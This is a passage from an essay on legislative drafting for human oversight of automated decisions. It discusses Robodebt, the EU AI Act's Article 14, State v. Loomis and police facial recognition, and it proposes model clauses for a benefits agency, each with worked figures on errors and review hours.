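| Justification | Withhold a refusal that lacks grounds | The evidence and the legal rule | Time to check each stated fact; legal training | Freedom to reject a drafted reason | Share of letters whose grounds an outsider can confirm |
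| Comprehensibility | Disclose the software's part in the decision | The data used, and the facts that changed the result | Time to talk; training in plain explanation | Freedom to disclose what embarrasses the agency | Share of claimants who can say why they lost and what they can do |

Formal authority to overrule an algorithm does little good if people risk punishment for using it. Many American states make doctors and pharmacists consult an algorithm before they prescribe or dispense controlled drugs. The company that makes it says its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But as Crootof and colleagues point out, a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the algorithm wrongly flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor collecting drugs, and doctors have little incentive to correct it.

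Performance targets can do similar damage. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management prioritised volume over accuracy and many employees processed them without proper review. A statute that gives officials the power to override automated decisions should also forbid quotas that penalise them for using that power.

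Success is hard to measure. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers are thinking. The EDPS describes a better method, used in airport security. Software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one. The benefits agency could similarly plant 50 wrong flags among its officials' files. If the officials cleared 20, the agency would estimate that they catch 40 percent of wrong flags, give or take about 14 points. It would also have to plant correct flags, to detect officials who clear everything.

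### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if they have all of the following:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it through.
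- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests due weight.

On this account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An effective overseer meets these conditions and also intends to do the job. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns its high rankings of people of colour. This person has the power, knowledge and self-control to oversee the system well, but uses them to cause the harm that oversight should prevent.

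How much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. The overseer of an admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem to the provider. A stop button that doesn't work only appears to give the overseer causal power.

A legislature can give overseers causal power directly, and can improve their epistemic access by requiring disclosure and training. Their self-control depends on working conditions such as shift lengths and caseloads. A statute can remove some of the conflicts that undermine good intentions, though it can't create the intentions themselves. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfair software. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager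 can't fulfil both duties.

Requiring overseers to explain themselves may make them pay closer attention, but it may also lead them to let an output stand because they would struggle to justify overriding it. If the benefits agency demands a written reason only for overrides, agreeing with the software becomes easier than overriding it, so officials should have to give a reason either way.

The four conditions suit error correction and bias correction best, since both aim to reduce a risk. They are too strict for an official whose only job is to make refusals comprehensible, because that job requires no causal power over the result. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that a different objective could lead to a different account.

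### What counts as meaningful involvement?

Data protection laws often apply only where no person is meaningfully involved in a decision, so the definition of involvement also determines who can avoid the rules.

| Source | What it requires of the person | Goal it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| European data protection authorities' guidance on the GDPR, 2018 | Authority and competence to change the decision; consideration of all the relevant data | Error correction |
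| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No list of powers; anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling | None in particular |
| UK privacy regulator's guidance from before that act | Weighing the recommendation along with other factors; authority and competence to go against it | Error correction, including situational correction |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Knowing how to interpret and use the output; analysing it with other relevant information; authority to make or change the decision | Error correction |

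The British act defines profiling as using software to evaluate personal characteristics. It leaves the rest of the test open and lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. California's definition is the easiest to apply because it lists three things an auditor can look for.

None of these definitions sets a minimum review time, protects the reviewer from pressure or requires the review to achieve any result. Suppose a Californian employer appoints a manager who understands the software's scores, looks through every application and is free to hire anyone. If the manager then rejects every applicant with a low score, the employer can still argue that a human was involved. In the SCHUFA judgment, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how heavily lenders relied on the score in practice.

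The EDPS calls oversight meaningful only if the person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, though it presents this as practical guidance and not legal interpretation. This definition fits the goal of improving performance, but it would be a poor test of whether a law applies. Most of the judges in the bail study would fail it however carefully they worked, and the benefits agency couldn't know whether the law covered its decisions until it had measured the effect of review. A legislature can use the reviewer's powers to define which decisions the law covers, and then impose a separate duty to measure results.

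### Article 14 as a piece of drafting

The stated aim of Article 14 of the AI Act is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Crootof and colleagues, writing about the 2021 draft, found it odd that legislators used the methods of product safety law to protect rights. A regulator can count deaths from train crashes, but it is much less clear how to measure whether an overseer has protected dignity. Crootof and colleagues also objected that the draft made nobody responsible for the human and machine as a whole, and did not require organisations using the system to provide training. Article 26 of the final act partly fixed this by requiring those organisations to choose trained overseers.

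Sterz and colleagues call the list in Article 14(4) a loose collection of items. The items range from a very specific stop button to the vague "properly understand". The list also requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention its input. If the benefits agency's software receives last year's wage records by mistake, an official who can't see which records went in will miss the error, even if they know exactly what a score of 87 means.

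The duty concerning automation bias is flawed in a different way, because it falls on the provider, who can control only some of the causes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* identifies the provision as apparently the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The provision requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. The bias occurs when the deployer's staff use the system, and psychologists trace it to the organisation and to people's motivation as well as to the software's design. A provider can put a notice on the screen, but it can't halve an official's caseload or stop a manager from discouraging overrides.

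Awareness is also a modest requirement, since an official can know that people trust computers too much and still trust them too much. In their paper, Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. As a start, they propose that the technical standards now in preparation refer to the current state of research on automation bias.

These faults make compliance hard to test. Langer and colleagues compare two methods. Checklists are cheap but may pass arrangements that don't work. Tests of overseers at work need specialists, may need repeating after an update or a staff change, and may not carry over to another workplace. They suggest using such tests where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the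 best one available.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist, developed with a bank, that turns Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act into guiding questions for companies that build recruitment software. Punzi and colleagues found that a company building on another firm's general-purpose model may lack the technical information to answer these questions. The employer who buys the software then knows even less about the system it has to oversee. The paper leaves measuring the checklist's effects to later work.

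### Warnings in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried warnings in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A trial judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a COMPAS score that rated him a high risk, and Loomis objected that he could not examine how the program worked. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores if the report containing them carried written warnings. Judges had to be told that the method was a trade secret, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggested it rated minority offenders too high, that such tools need to be kept up to date, and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

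*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the idea on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants judged past cases, from a set of fifty, in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings in plain language and added that the program's predictions were not very accurate.

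The participants were not judges, and they were deciding on bail rather than a sentence, so judges might respond differently when sentencing. Still, the result makes sense, because a warning that scores are sometimes wrong doesn't help a reader tell which ones are.

The Wisconsin court also required judges to support the sentence with reasons independent of the score. This requirement is much better drafted than the warnings because it has an identifiable goal (justification) and a higher court can read and test the reasons. But a judge could still follow the score first and find reasons afterwards.

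### Drafting for facial recognition

Crootof and colleagues work through the example of a hypothetical regulator who fears that police will arrest the wrong person after a mistaken face match, and who has decided to add a human to the process. They take that decision as given without endorsing it.

A regulator drafting a law on police use of facial recognition first names the human reviewer's role. That role is most likely corrective, which means catching false matches in general and also protecting women and people of colour, whom the software misidentifies more often. The regulator then considers the legal and social setting, which in the United States includes constitutional limits on searches and the long history of police surveillance of Black communities. The regulator may notice here that some objections to facial recognition concern police power rather than accuracy. Adding a reviewer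 does not address those objections, and Crootof and colleagues think it could amount to "ethics washing".

If the regulator still wants a reviewer, the rules must let that person succeed. The police would be allowed to buy only software that meets a minimum standard of accuracy and has been tested with human reviewers. The regulator would decide how to train reviewers, whether they may be outside contractors, and how secure their jobs are if they report problems. Reviewers would also need reports, tests or audits to examine the system's record over time.

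American railway rules show how detailed such requirements can become. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must ensure that the operator gets adequate warning and an explanation of the system's actions. They must also put displays close to the related controls and use no more than seven colours. The nuclear regulator puts its detailed requirements in separate guidelines of 563 pages, while the medical devices regulator sets more general principles. All three regulate machines that can kill, which justifies the expense of these requirements.

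One of the railway rules would put little burden on a benefits agency. It requires companies to write down their assumptions about human performance so that they can compare them with experience later. If the agency had to record that it expects officials to catch 40 percent of wrong flags, somebody could check whether they do.

### Five versions of one clause

The wording "A human shall review each decision" has a problem even apart from the question of powers, because "each decision" includes the claims that the agency pays. In the running example, the software flags 1,500 claims, 600 of them wrongly, and passes 8,500, including 400 fraudulent ones. Suppose again that an official corrects 40 percent of wrong outputs and overturns 5 percent of correct ones, in both groups of claims.

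| What the official reviews | Errors repaired | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review | Hours, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,500 flagged claims | 240 | 45 | 805 | 250 |
| The 8,500 passed claims | 160 | 405 | 1,245 | 1,417 |
| All 10,000 | 400 | 450 | 1,050 | 1,667 |

Changing "each decision" to "each refusal" would turn a loss of accuracy into a gain and save about 1,400 hours. Real officials would probably make mistakes at different rates in the two groups, but the legislature should at least know which group it means.

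For performance improvement, the clause could read:

> The agency shall have officials review the kinds of claim for which tests show that officials and software together make fewer errors than either alone. It shall repeat the tests every year on random samples and end review where review no longer reduces errors. In these tests, one wrongful refusal counts as [three] wrongful payments.

This wording omits "each" because reviewing every claim may do harm. The number in brackets is a value judgement for the legislature to make. Testing each kind of claim separately also makes the effect of review easier to see. Suppose the software is unsure about 2,000 claims and gets 600 of them wrong. In a sample of 300 of these claims, the official would correct about 36 errors and introduce 10 or 11, a difference that random variation would rarely eliminate. In a sample of 300 from the whole caseload,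 the official would correct about 12 errors and introduce 13 or 14, so the agency would learn almost nothing.

A clause for error correction is about the individual claimant:

> Before a refusal takes effect, an official shall read the claimant's file, tell the claimant which facts count against the claim and consider the reply. The official shall reverse the software's finding if the evidence does not support it. The agency shall allow officials an average of at least 30 minutes for each refusal, and shall not set quotas for refusals or penalise officials for honest overrides.

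This clause replaces "review" with actions that others can observe an official doing or not doing. It also lets the official learn facts that the software lacks. Thirty minutes for each of 1,500 flagged claims comes to 750 hours, a little under half of one official's working year, which the legislature would have to fund. The clause does not address the 400 missed frauds.

Bias correction needs a different person looking at different material:

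> Every year, a reviewer outside the claims department shall use a random sample of final decisions to compare how often the agency wrongly refuses honest claimants from each group. If one group's rate exceeds another's by more than [a quarter], and chance does not readily explain the difference, the reviewer shall look for the cause. The reviewer may order the agency to change its data, rules or software, or to stop using the software.

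The reviewer examines final decisions, so the clause also covers gaps that officials create. The clause has to mention chance because gaps can arise even when an agency treats two equally large groups alike. In a sample of 60 wrongful refusals, luck alone would give one group over 25% more refusals than the other more than a third of the time. The legislature must still choose the groups and the size of gap it will tolerate, choices it could avoid by writing "a human shall review each decision".

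For justification, the clause should make the refusal depend on the reasons:

> A refusal takes effect only when an official has written down the facts the agency relies on, the evidence for each fact, and the rule that makes those facts grounds for refusal. A risk score is not evidence for this purpose. If the official cannot state such grounds, the agency shall pay the claim.

The official does not need to know why the software flagged the claim, or to have a say over the claims it passed, but must be able to withhold a refusal that has no grounds. Some of the 900 correctly flagged frauds will leave no proof in the file, and the agency will have to pay those claims. Legislators should expect an argument about this consequence of the goal.

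The last version, for comprehensibility, gives the official no power over the result:

> When the agency refuses a claim, it shall tell the claimant in plain language what part software played, which data about the claimant the software used, and which facts, if different, would have changed its output. If the claimant asks, an official with access to this information shall explain it in conversation and pass any new fact to someone who can reopen the claim.

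This clause would have required the Dutch tax authority to show its staff the scorecards it kept from them. The agency could test the clause by asking a sample of claimants why they lost and what they could do next, then comparing their answers with the record.

### When goals conflict

A legislature may want several of these clauses at once, and they can conflict. In the example, reviewing the passed claims catches 160 frauds but wrongly refuses 405 honest people. People who care mainly about fraud and people who care mainly about wrongful accusations will disagree on whether to do it. Requiring "review" doesn't settle that disagreement, but the legislature can settle it by specifying how many wrongful refusals count as equal to one missed fraud. On these figures, the review is worthwhile only if the legislature considers a missed fraud more than two and a half times as bad as a wrongful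 refusal.

Sometimes the conflict arises because one person has two jobs. An official who signs refusals all day is poorly placed to judge whether the whole process is fair. Baum and Laux propose layers of oversight, in which different people check individual decisions, patterns across decisions, and compliance with the law. Where the agency can't afford a second person, they suggest that the system show the official where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

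Separate posts don't help when the agency has to choose between two repairs. Suppose 200 honest people in group A and 400 in group B are wrongly flagged for refusal, and the engineers have time to fix one fault. The first fault mismatches wages and causes 150 of the wrong flags in group A. The second counts transfers from abroad as income and causes 100 in group B. Fixing the wage fault leaves 450 wrong flags, but group B then has eight times as many as group A. Fixing the transfer fault leaves 500, and the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. A statute could require the agency to reduce wrongful refusals as far as possible, unless that would leave one group with more than twice the rate of another. The engineers would then fix the transfer fault. Another legislature might reasonably prefer to clear the 50 extra people, as long as its statute says so.

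Legislators who require a human reviewer for the sake of dignity should state that goal in the law too, and state that they will accept some loss of accuracy. Otherwise a court or an auditor may judge the reviewer by the number of errors caught and conclude that the requirement has failed.

### Goals or positions?

Goldenfein (2026) doubts that general goals are the right place to start. *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) argues that scholars treat human oversight as one generic thing, and so overlook what it does inside a particular organisation. Goldenfein instead sorts the law by the overseer's position. The law may require a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input", and each has a different relationship to the organisation that controls the automation. Managers can use these positions to balance legal compliance,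 efficiency and liability, whatever the legislators intended.

At the benefits agency, the final decision-maker might be the official who signs refusals, and the system operator might be a technician who monitors the flow of claims and can halt it. The supply chain input might be a contractor's employee who checks scanned payslips before the software reads them. A clause that gives "the reviewer" authority to reverse a refusal would not help that employee, who never sees refusals. A right to spend 30 minutes on each file would not help much either if the contractor pays by the document, because working more slowly would reduce the employee's pay.

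This is a good objection to "a human shall review each decision", and to any clause that names a goal but lets the agency choose who pursues it. It is a less persuasive reason to drop goals, because an official who signs refusals may be there to catch wrong flags or to give reasons, and these jobs need different information and different measures of success. Goldenfein also relies on the claim that studies consistently find that human oversight does not improve performance. That claim is too strong, because a minority of bail judges did better than the algorithm, and in some experiments people and software together did better than either alone.

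The redrafted clauses already partly follow this approach, since they specify an official who handles the claim or a reviewer outside the claims department. If the agency could hire contractors for this work, the clauses would need one more sentence requiring it to give them the same access to files and claimants, and the same protection when they disagree with the software.
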